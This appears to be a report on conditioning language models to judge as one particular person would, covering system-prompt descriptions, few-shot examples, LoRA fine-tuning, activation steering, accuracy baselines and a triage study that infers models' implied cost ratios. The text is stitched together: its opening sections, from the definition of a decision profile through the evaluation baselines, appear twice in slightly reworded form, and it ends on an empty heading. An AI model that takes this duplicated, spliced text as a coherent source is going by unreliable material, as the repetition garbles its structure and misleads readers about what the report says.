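# Making a language model judge as one person would: prompts, examples, fine-tuning and activation steering

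## What it means to give a model one person's judgment

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer people, and many users now bring them decisions as well as writing tasks. How a model weighs the considerations in a decision is a product of its training. Researchers have looked for ways to replace that built-in weighting with one person's. They start from a description of how the person decides, called a decision profile, which may consist of stated priorities, scores on attributes such as fairness or caution, or a record of past decisions. Conditioning is any method that makes a general model follow a given profile.

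Suppose a car has hit a thief and the person who was trying to stop him, and a medic has to choose whom to treat first. One competent medic would start with the thief because his injuries are more serious, while another might think that someone hurt while stopping a crime has the better claim. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave this case to a small open model, Mistral-7B. Without a profile, the model chose the thief because of his injuries. When they prompted it for high "moral desert", roughly the view that deserving people should come first, it chose the person who had tried to stop him.

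Real doctors split in much the same way. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 US physicians to decide 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. They also put each dilemma to 12 language models, ten times each, and 11 of them gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases.

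To find the priorities behind these choices, the team marked each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then fitted the weights that best explained each decision-maker's choices. Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for the four models furthest from them. The exact figures depend on who marks the options. When other physicians redid the marking, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians was fairly stable.

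A patient who consults one of these models therefore gets advice based on a single, very stable set of priorities that neither the patient nor the doctor chose. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, concludes that a model's default "is not neutral", because it always gives different errors some relative weight. If the model has to apply somebody's priorities, there is a fair case for using those of the person responsible for the decision or the person who will live with it.

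Three uses recur in the literature. A doctor or commander could delegate triage to a model that ranks casualties by the doctor's or commander's own priorities. A company or research group could use models conditioned on personal descriptions to judge policies, content or system outputs in place of people, as *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) describes. A model could also help others decide for a patient who can no longer decide for themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, partly because relatives struggle to guess what the patient would want.

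### Sounding like someone, pleasing someone, deciding like someone

A model can resemble a person in ways that have little to do with judgment. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates one of its authors in chat, built using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous parties and had to pick out the author. The topics were imaginary group problems, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In an earlier round with human impostors, the judges had relied on vocabulary, personality and biographical facts. A system could do very well on this test and still get the author's serious decisions wrong. Digital twins are models conditioned to answer or act as one real individual, and *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for them, therefore scores a twin's mindset separately from its linguistic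 expression.

Giving a person answers they like is also a different aim from judging as they would. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested an assistant that adapts to its user, and participants preferred its replies to generic ones in 62% of comparisons. They also preferred replies that asked before acting, which is a sensible thing to want from an assistant but doesn't show what they would have done themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared replies to workplace situations and generally favoured the ones that sounded more like them, so a high preference score may partly reflect imitation of tone.

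Deciding as the person would is the aim that matters for triage and for surrogates. In medical ethics, the standard for this is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a counterfactual question (what would this patient have decided, in these circumstances, if they had the capacity to decide?) and a duty to act on the answer.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) shows that a model can write fluent customer messages without reproducing customers' decisions, although the study covers a population and not one person. It used 2,790 real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model received the conversation so far and the customer's demographic profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified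 the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. For customers who went on to pay, the classifications of real and simulated messages nearly matched. For those who did not, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed deliberation, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the model that it was free to lose interest shifted much of the error to the buyers and left the gap between the groups almost as large.

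The best method also depends on the aim. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which further training captured a person's everyday chat style better, while looking up the person's old messages worked better for opinions and preferences.

### Four ways to condition a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine them with billions of stored numbers called weights. At the end it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. There are three places to intervene in this process. Prompts and examples change the input text, fine-tuning changes the weights, and activation steering changes the intermediate results between layers.

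**Describing the person.** In chat systems, a developer can describe the person in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains that software joins the system prompt and all later messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. A sentence such as "You treat the worst injuries first, whoever the patient is" therefore shifts the probabilities of what follows in the same way as any other text, and its effect disappears when the developer deletes it. Lambert also notes that formatting alone can lower a model's score on a test from 60% to nearly zero.

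**Showing past decisions.** Few-shot examples are solved cases in the prompt. A developer might paste in eight accidents, each followed by the medic's choice, then add a new accident and leave the choice blank. The model tends to continue the pattern, and its weights don't change. The medic doesn't have to put their priorities into words, which helps because physicians' stated values and their actual decisions often diverge, as Chandak and colleagues point out. But many rules fit eight cases. The medic may have decided by severity, age or distance to the hospital, and nobody can tell from the prompt which of these the model has followed.

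**Changing the weights.** In fine-tuning, a training program shows the model a case and checks what probability it gave to the decision the person really made. If that was 30%, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it higher, and then moves on to the next case. Formally it minimises the average of −log p(decision | case). Doing this to every weight of a large model is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual shortcut. The original weights stay frozen while the program trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model then uses

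W' = W + γBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536. For GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, the method cut the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000.

Adapters suit personal profiles because one server can hold many of them alongside a single copy of the model, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. The company also found in its experiments that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets. They are less convenient for an inspector because, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, the adapter is commonly added into the original weights before use and no longer exists separately. Someone with a copy of the original model could recover the adapter's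 changes by subtracting the original weights, but would get only a table of unlabelled numbers.

**Steering the activations.** The intermediate results are called activations: at each layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, h. Activation steering adds a fixed list v to it while the model runs:

h' = h + αv.

To obtain v, a researcher writes contrasting prompts, for example some that call for a cautious medic and some that call for a bold one, and records the activations at one layer as the model responds. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages,

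v = mean(h under the cautious prompts) − mean(h under the bold prompts).

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used five prompts for each side of a trait and 20 questions with each prompt, for 200 recordings per trait. A profile with several traits can use a sum of vectors, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, with a separate strength for each.

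| Method | Data about the person | Access to the model | What remains to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Stated priorities, survey answers or an interview | Text input only, so any commercial model will do | The whole description, in ordinary language |
| Few-shot examples | A handful of past decisions, with the facts of each case | Text input only | The examples, but not the rule the model takes from them |
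| Fine-tuning | A larger record of decisions or ratings, sometimes with other people's added | The weights, or a provider's training service | The training data, if the builder shares it, and the changed weights |
| Activation steering | Contrasting prompts or answers that isolate a trait | The weights and the software that runs them | The vector, the layer and the value of α |

The methods can also be combined. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), for instance, uses a description, a shared adapter and a personal steering vector in the same twin.

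### What a good result would look like

Controllability is how closely behaviour follows the requested profile, in both direction and strength. A medic may treat desert (what each patient deserves) as a tie-breaker between similar injuries. A model that treats a bruised hero before a dying thief has moved in the right direction, but too far to be useful to that medic. Bas and Novak found that increasing α in the steering formula strengthens the trait only up to a point, after which the trait fades, so α is not a simple control for strength.

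A profile should also hold under distribution shift, when the cases a model later handles differ from those used to set it up. For example, the builder may have had only reports of road accidents, and the first real emergency may be a chemical leak. The medic would apply the same priorities to the leak, but the model may rely on something that merely coincided with those priorities in the accident reports, such as which casualty the report mentioned first.

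Leakage is any trait or behaviour that appears as a side effect of changing a model. If a builder makes a model more cautious and it also becomes vaguer about doses, the vagueness is leakage. It is easy to miss because a test of caution will not measure it.

Auditability is how well someone other than the builder can find out which profile a model follows and why it made its decisions. A readable prompt helps, but the model's explanations are a weak guide. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the models' written answers mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, yet the models made the same choice nearly every time. An auditor who read only the explanations would have thought the models' decisions more balanced than they were. The researchers found the models' priorities by counting their decisions.

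### How to tell whether it worked

The basic test uses held-out decisions, which the person has made but the model has not seen. Accuracy is the share the model gets right. The held-out decisions must be kept strictly separate from the material the model is given. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans and removed test questions that overlapped in substance with the interviews or with other survey questions, because a model could otherwise have copied the answer. An incapacitated patient cannot make the decision that matters, so it can never be in the test set, and any evidence has to come from the patient's earlier choices.

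People are not fully consistent, and a model's accuracy should be interpreted with that in mind. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time. This figure, called the test-retest ceiling, is a benchmark for good performance, but a model can in principle exceed it. Someone who picks option A over option B 80% of the time will agree with themselves only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always answers A will be right 80% of the time.

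The lower reference point is the score a model could get without any insight into the person. On the same survey questions, random guessing would have been right 35% of the time, and giving every participant the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. The second score, which requires knowing only what Americans tend to say, is about 20 points below participants' consistency with themselves. When the decisions are all of one kind, a stricter baseline is to guess the person's own most frequent answer every time, which would be right 85% of the time for a doctor who admits 85% of patients.

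Published scores can be misleading without such baselines. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave twins all the survey data available on each person and reports an average accuracy of 0.748, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 0.629, and twins given only demographic data did about as well as those given all the data. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the correlation between these twins' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only 0.20.

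Even a model that beats the baselines may have little information about the individual. McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?*, imagined a system that is told an unconscious woman is strongly religious, finds that 97% of other strongly religious patients want life support in all circumstances, and reports with 94% confidence that she does too. Such a system could be right about most patients while using only one fact about each. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for models trained on a patient's emails and posts. If those contain relevant evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it directly, and if they don't, the model can at best rely on what similar people want. This seems too strict to me in general, because a hundred small choices might reveal a priority that no single message states.

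## What it means to give a model one person's judgment

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are models trained further to answer people, and many users now bring them decisions as well as writing tasks. A model weighs the considerations in a decision in whatever way its training produced. Researchers have looked for ways to replace that weighting with one particular person's. They start from a decision profile, a description of how the person decides, which may consist of stated priorities, scores on attributes such as fairness or caution, or a record of past decisions. Conditioning is any method that makes a general model follow a given profile.

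Suppose a car has hit a thief and the person who was trying to stop him. The thief is more seriously injured, and a medic has to choose whom to treat first. One competent medic would treat the thief first because his injuries are worse, while another might think the person who tried to stop the crime has the better claim. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave this case to Mistral-7B, a small open model. Without a profile, the model chose the thief because of his injuries. When they prompted it for high "moral desert", roughly the view that deserving people should come first, it chose the other casualty.

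Real doctors also split over hard cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 US physicians to decide 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the 50, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. They then gave each dilemma to 12 language models ten times, and 11 of the models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas.

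To find the priorities behind these choices, the team marked each option as promoting, violating or not affecting four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They then fitted the weights that best explained each decision-maker's choices. Autonomy received 43.7% of the weight for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for the four models furthest from them. The exact figures depend on who marks the options. When other physicians redid the marking, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed fairly similar.

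A patient who consults one of these models therefore gets a single, very stable set of priorities that neither the patient nor the doctor chose. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, notes that a model's default behaviour "is not neutral", because it always gives some relative weight to different errors. If a model has to reflect somebody's priorities, there is a fair case for using those of the person responsible for the decision or the person who will live with it.

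Three uses recur in the literature. A doctor or commander could delegate triage to a model that ranks casualties by that person's own priorities. A company or research group could use simulated evaluators, which are models that follow a persona description and judge policies, content or system outputs (*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, 2025). A model could also help predict which treatment a patient would want when the patient can no longer say, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

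### Sounding like someone, pleasing someone, deciding like someone

A model can resemble a person in ways that have little to do with judgment. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ten years of one author's messages to imitate that author in chat. The author's friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous parties and had to say which was the author. The topics were imaginary group problems, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In an earlier study with human impostors, the judges had relied on word choice, personality and biographical facts. A system could do very well on this test and still get the author's serious decisions wrong. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital twins (models conditioned to answer or act as one real individual), accordingly scores a twin's mindset separately from its linguistic expression.

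Giving a person answers they like is also different from judging as they would. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested an assistant that adapts to its user, and participants preferred its replies to generic ones in 62% of comparisons. They also preferred replies that asked before acting, which is a sensible preference to have about an assistant but doesn't show what the participants would have done themselves. Preference ratings can also depend on style. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants comparing replies to workplace situations generally favoured the ones that sounded more like them, so a high preference score may partly reflect imitation of tone.

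For triage and for surrogates, the relevant aim is to decide as the person would. Medical ethics calls this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a counterfactual question about what this patient would have decided in these circumstances, if able to decide, and a duty to act on the answer. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, human surrogates often answer the question wrongly and find the responsibility very stressful.

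*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) shows how much a model's decisions can differ from those of the people it simulates, even when it talks fluently, although it studied a population and not one person. It used real conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a model received everything said so far, plus the customer's demographic profile, and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. For customers who eventually paid, the classifications of real and simulated messages nearly matched. For those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, while 21.9% of the real messages showed deliberation, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones.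 Telling the model that it was free to lose interest shifted the error onto the buyers and left the gap between the two groups almost as large.

The choice of method also depends on the aim. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which further training better captured a person's everyday chat style, while methods that look up the person's old messages did better on opinions and preferences.

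### Four ways to condition a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which combine them with billions of stored numbers called weights. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The four methods in this report intervene at three points. Prompts and examples change the input text, fine-tuning changes the weights, and activation steering changes the intermediate results between layers.

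The simplest method is to describe the person in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that software joins the system prompt and all later messages into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. A sentence such as "You treat the worst injuries first, whoever the patient is" shifts the probabilities of what follows, as any other text would, and its effect disappears when the developer deletes it. Small details can matter, and Lambert notes that formatting alone can take a model's score on a test from 60% to nearly zero.

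Few-shot examples are solved cases in the prompt. A developer might paste in descriptions of eight accidents, each followed by the medic's choice, then add a new accident and leave the choice blank. The model tends to continue the pattern, and its weights don't change. The medic never has to put their priorities into words, which helps because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, physicians' stated values and their clinical decisions can differ. But many rules fit eight cases. The medic may have gone by severity, age or distance to the hospital, and nobody can tell from the prompt which of these the model has followed.

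Fine-tuning changes the weights. A training program shows the model a case and checks what probability it gave to the decision the person really made. If that was 30%, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made it higher, and then moves on to the next case. Formally it minimises the average of −log p(decision | case). Doing this to every weight of a large model is expensive, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a popular shortcut. The original weights stay frozen while the program trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For a weight matrix W, the model then uses

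W' = W + γBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536. For GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, the method can cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000.

Adapters suit personal profiles because one server can hold many of them alongside a single copy of the model, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. The company also found in experiments that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets. But they are less convenient to inspect. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the practice of adding the adapter to the original weights before use, which leaves no separate adapter to examine. Someone with a copy of the original model could recover the adapter's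 changes by subtraction, but would get only a table of unlabelled numbers.

Activation steering works on the intermediate results, or activations. At each layer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, h, and steering adds a fixed list v to it while the model runs:

h' = h + αv.

To obtain v, a researcher writes contrasting prompts, for example some that call for a cautious medic and some that call for a bold one, and records the activations at one layer as the model responds. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

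v = mean(h under the cautious prompts) − mean(h under the bold prompts).

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used five prompts for each side of a trait and 20 questions with each prompt, which gave 200 recordings per trait. A profile with several traits can use a sum of vectors, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, with a separate strength for each trait.

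| Method | Data about the person | Access to the model | What remains to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Stated priorities, survey answers or an interview | Text input only, so a commercial chat model will do | The whole description, in ordinary language |
| Few-shot examples | A handful of past decisions, with the facts of each case | Text input only | The examples, but not the rule the model takes from them |
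| Fine-tuning | A larger record of decisions or ratings, sometimes with other people's added | The weights, or a provider's training service | The training data, if the builder shares it, and the changed weights |
| Activation steering | Contrasting prompts or answers that isolate a trait | The weights and the software that runs them | The vector, the layer and the value of α |

Researchers can also combine these methods. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), for instance, tests AI twins that can have a description, a shared adapter and a personal steering vector at once.

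### What a good result would look like

Controllability is how closely behaviour follows the requested profile, in its strength as well as its direction. For example, a medic may consider what patients deserve only to break ties between similar injuries. A model that treats a bruised hero before a dying thief gives this factor too much weight to be useful to that medic. The α in the steering formula gives only limited control over strength, since Bas and Novak found that the trait typically grows with α up to a point and then fades.

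A profile should also hold under distribution shift, when the cases a model handles differ from those used to set it up. For example, the builder may have had only road accident reports, and the first real emergency may be a chemical leak. The medic would apply the same priorities to the leak, but the model may have learned something that merely coincided with those priorities in the accident reports, such as which casualty the report mentioned first.

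Leakage is any trait or behaviour that a model gains as a side effect of an intended change. If a builder tries to make a model more cautious and it also becomes vaguer about doses, the vagueness is leakage. It is easy to miss because a test of caution doesn't measure it.

Auditability is how well someone other than the builder can find out what profile a model follows and why it decided as it did. A readable prompt helps, but the model's own explanations are a weak guide. In the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, the models' written answers mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of each dilemma counting equally, yet the models made the same choice nearly every time. An auditor who read only the explanations would have thought the models more open to either side than they were. The researchers found the models' priorities by counting their decisions.

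### How to tell whether it worked

The basic test uses held-out decisions, which the person has made but the builder has not shown the model. Accuracy is the share the model gets right. The separation has to be strict, because a model can copy an answer from material that overlaps with the test. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans and removed test questions that overlapped in substance with the interviews or with other survey questions. An incapacitated patient can't make the decision that matters, so it can never be in the test set, and any evidence of accuracy has to come from choices the patient made earlier.

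People are not fully consistent. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, two weeks apart, and the two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time. This figure is called the test-retest ceiling. It is a benchmark for good performance, but a model can in principle beat it. Someone who picks option A over option B 80% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always answers A will be right 80% of the time.

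The lower end of the scale is the score available without any insight into the person. On the same survey questions, random guessing would have been right 35% of the time, and giving every participant the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Predicting what Americans tend to say therefore scores about 20 points below participants' consistency with themselves. When the decisions are all of one kind, another baseline is to guess the person's own most frequent answer every time. For a doctor who admits 85% of patients, always guessing "admit" is right 85% of the time.

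Good scores can look less impressive when compared with such baselines. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave twins all the survey data available on each person and reports an average accuracy of 0.748, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 0.629 on that scale, and the twins with all the data did not significantly beat twins that had only demographic data.

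A model that beats the baselines may still use little information about the individual. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) imagines a system with data showing that an unconscious woman is strongly religious and that 97% of other strongly religious patients want life support in all circumstances. The system predicts with 94% confidence that she does too. It could be right about most patients while using very little information about each. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) presents a related dilemma for models trained on a patient's digital footprint. If the footprint contains relevant evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it directly, and if it does not, the model can at best fall back on what similar people want. The dilemma is probably too strict, because a hundred small choices might reveal a priority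 that no single message states, though testing is needed to show whether a given model has found one.

A swap control tests whether accuracy falls when one person's data is replaced with someone else's and everything else stays the same. *PRIME* (2025) replaced the text profile and adapter of each user of a discussion forum with those of similar, middling and dissimilar users, and every measure dropped. *Necessary for What?* (2026) shuffles whole profiles among survey respondents. Accuracy may fall in a crude swap simply because the other person's records are worse examples of the task, so *Less Is Personal* (2026) also replaces individual records with other users' records of similar content and relevance. If accuracy still falls, the cause is more likely to be the change of person.

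Depending on these measures, 70% accuracy can mean quite different things. The numbers below are invented. Each medic has made 200 held-out choices between two casualties, and the model gets 70% of them right for each medic.

| | Always guessing the medic's most frequent answer | Medic asked again | Model with the medic's profile | Model with another medic's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 50% | 75% | 70% | 52% |
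| Medic B | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Medic C | 50% | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| Medic D | 50% | 95% | 70% | 52% |

The result for Medic A is good. The model covers 20 of the 25 points between the baseline and the medic's own consistency, and nearly all of that gain disappears with the wrong profile. The result for Medic B is worthless because a rule such as "always treat the worse injury" would score the same, and B's own judgment was needed in the 30% of cases where B departs from that rule. Medic C's model predicts how medics in general decide, so it might be a decent triage tool, but it has not captured C's own judgment. Medic D's model has learned something real about D, but it still gets three in ten decisions wrong even though D almost never changes their mind.

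The number of decisions also matters. On an even split, coin-flipping would almost never score 70% over 200 decisions, but it plausibly could over ten. In the imitation game of Wellyanto and colleagues, judges picked the system over one of the author's friends in 7 of 10 rounds, and coin-flipping would give a result at least that lopsided about a third of the time.

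## Stating a person's priorities in the prompt: emergency triage

A decision profile can be as short as a single number. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a triage study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, examines one decision, whether a patient should go to the emergency department now. The only priority it considers is how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send in someone who didn't need to go. That number leaves out almost everything that attribute scores or a long interview would record about a person, but it lets anyone calculate what a decision-maker with that priority should do in each case and measure how far a model departs from it.

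### From a priority to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Sending in a patient who doesn't need it has a cost, c₁, and keeping home a patient who does need it has another, c₂. The expected cost of sending the patient is (1 − p)c₁, and the expected cost of not sending them is pc₂. Sending is the better choice when

pc₂ > (1 − p)c₁.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Writing r = c₂/c₁ and dividing both sides by c₁ gives pr > 1 − p, or

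p > 1/(1 + r).

The study tested seven values of this cost ratio:

| Cost of a missed emergency, relative to an unnecessary visit (r) | Send the patient when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

Suppose two clinicians see the same man and agree that there is a 12% chance he needs emergency care. The first thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Her threshold for sending a patient to hospital is therefore 9%, so she sends him. The second works in a remote clinic, where the trip to hospital takes most of a day, and puts the ratio at five. Her threshold is 17%, so she tells him to stay at home and see a doctor tomorrow. More medical knowledge would not bring their decisions together, because they differ only in how they weigh the two errors.

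The formula treats all missed emergencies as equally bad. A clinician who would accept a higher risk of missing a fracture than of missing a stroke needs at least two ratios.

### Finding the ratio a model already acts on

The cases come from Ramaswamy and colleagues' stress test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. The service missed more than half of the emergencies, and advised patients with conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis to get checked within a day or two. The model may not have recognised the danger, or it may have recognised it but applied too high a threshold.

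To separate the two explanations, the researchers queried each model twice about each patient, using the same description in separate conversations. One query asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. The other asked whether the patient should go in immediately, yes or no. One patient was a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now felt fine.

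The two sets of answers together reveal a threshold. If a model gives four patients probabilities of 5%, 8%, 20% and 40% and sends in only the last two, its threshold lies between 8% and 20%. Since r = (1 − threshold)/threshold, it acts as if a missed emergency were between 4 and 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic model, in which

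probability of sending = 1/(1 + exp((1 − p)c₁ − pc₂)),

and took the ratio that best explained all the decisions. A rule with a single ratio reproduced roughly 80% to 100% of each model's decisions.

Physicians had written the original cases, and Ramaswamy and colleagues had made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The main analysis used 576 versions, of which 64 were clear emergencies and 512 were not. It left out 384 versions in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department at once. The 64 emergencies come from only four cases, so any percentage of emergencies caught is less certain than it would be with 64 different patients. The researchers could use all 1,248 versions to estimate cost ratios, including the unclear cases and 288 textbook ones, because these estimates compare a model's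 decisions with its own probabilities and don't require a correct answer.

The study tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three settings for reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratios ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety, and they differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that upgrades its model, or turns down the reasoning to save money, may therefore change its triage policy without knowing it.

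In the main analysis, ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent in about 10% of the other patients. The models from the other two companies caught 94% to 100% and sent in 12% to 28% of the others. Yet all the models were good at ranking patients by risk. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. The study concludes that most of the difference came from thresholds rather than medical knowledge.

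I think this is only partly right for ChatGPT Health. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It then caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone would normally have increased those too, so the model's default decisions must also have been worse than its own probabilities allowed. The study also suggests that the service may not have weighed the two errors by any single ratio.

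### How closely the models followed a stated ratio

The researchers stated a priority by adding the two costs to the question, for example 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and telling the model to minimise the expected cost. They then estimated the cost ratio from the model's new decisions and compared it with the stated ratio.

GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. The implied ratios of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extremes such as 0.1 and 100. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely responded to the stated ratio. They favoured safety whatever the prompt said, so a doctor who tested one only with a cautious ratio could easily conclude that it was following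 instructions.

A dampened response is easier to correct for than an unpredictable one. A builder who has measured how a Claude model responds could state a more extreme ratio than the clinician wants and get roughly the right behaviour, at least away from the ends of the range. Stating the threshold instead of the costs made little difference.

Several models could apply a requested ratio, but the researchers chose the seven ratios themselves, so these results don't show that a model can reproduce a particular clinician. To get a real clinician's profile, someone would have to ask that clinician for probabilities and decisions on a set of cases and estimate the ratio in the same way. The prompt was also more mathematical than most doctors' instructions would be, and the researchers didn't test what ratio a model would apply if told to "err on the side of caution".

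Even a model that follows the ratio perfectly can make bad decisions, because it applies the threshold to its own probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose that 15% of the patients a model rates at 5% really need emergency care. A clinician with a ratio of ten would want them sent in, but the model would keep them at home. The study's remedy is to have clinicians review a sample of local cases and pick the threshold that works best for that model. Ordinary software can then compare the model's probability with the threshold. I find this version of the method the most attractive because the software applies the clinician's priority exactly and an auditor can read that priority in one line. This version only works for decisions that depend on one probability and two kinds of error.

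This approach assumes that a model bases its decisions on the probability it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four diagnostic tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If the reported probability contains everything relevant that the model has taken from a case, then the model's decision should add no information about the patient's true condition. The decisions did add some information, but only a little for the strongest models.

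Asking a model for its priorities works much less well. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout what relative costs they would use in diagnosis. The models' answers accounted for only 24% to 58% of their decisions. Costs inferred from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%, but had the advantage of being fitted to those same decisions.

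In that experiment, giving the models the correct probability for each patient should have changed only their beliefs, but it also changed their implied costs and made them less willing to defer a diagnosis. Stated costs were also less reliable than in the later triage study. They moved GPT-5 in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Training a model to apply any ratio

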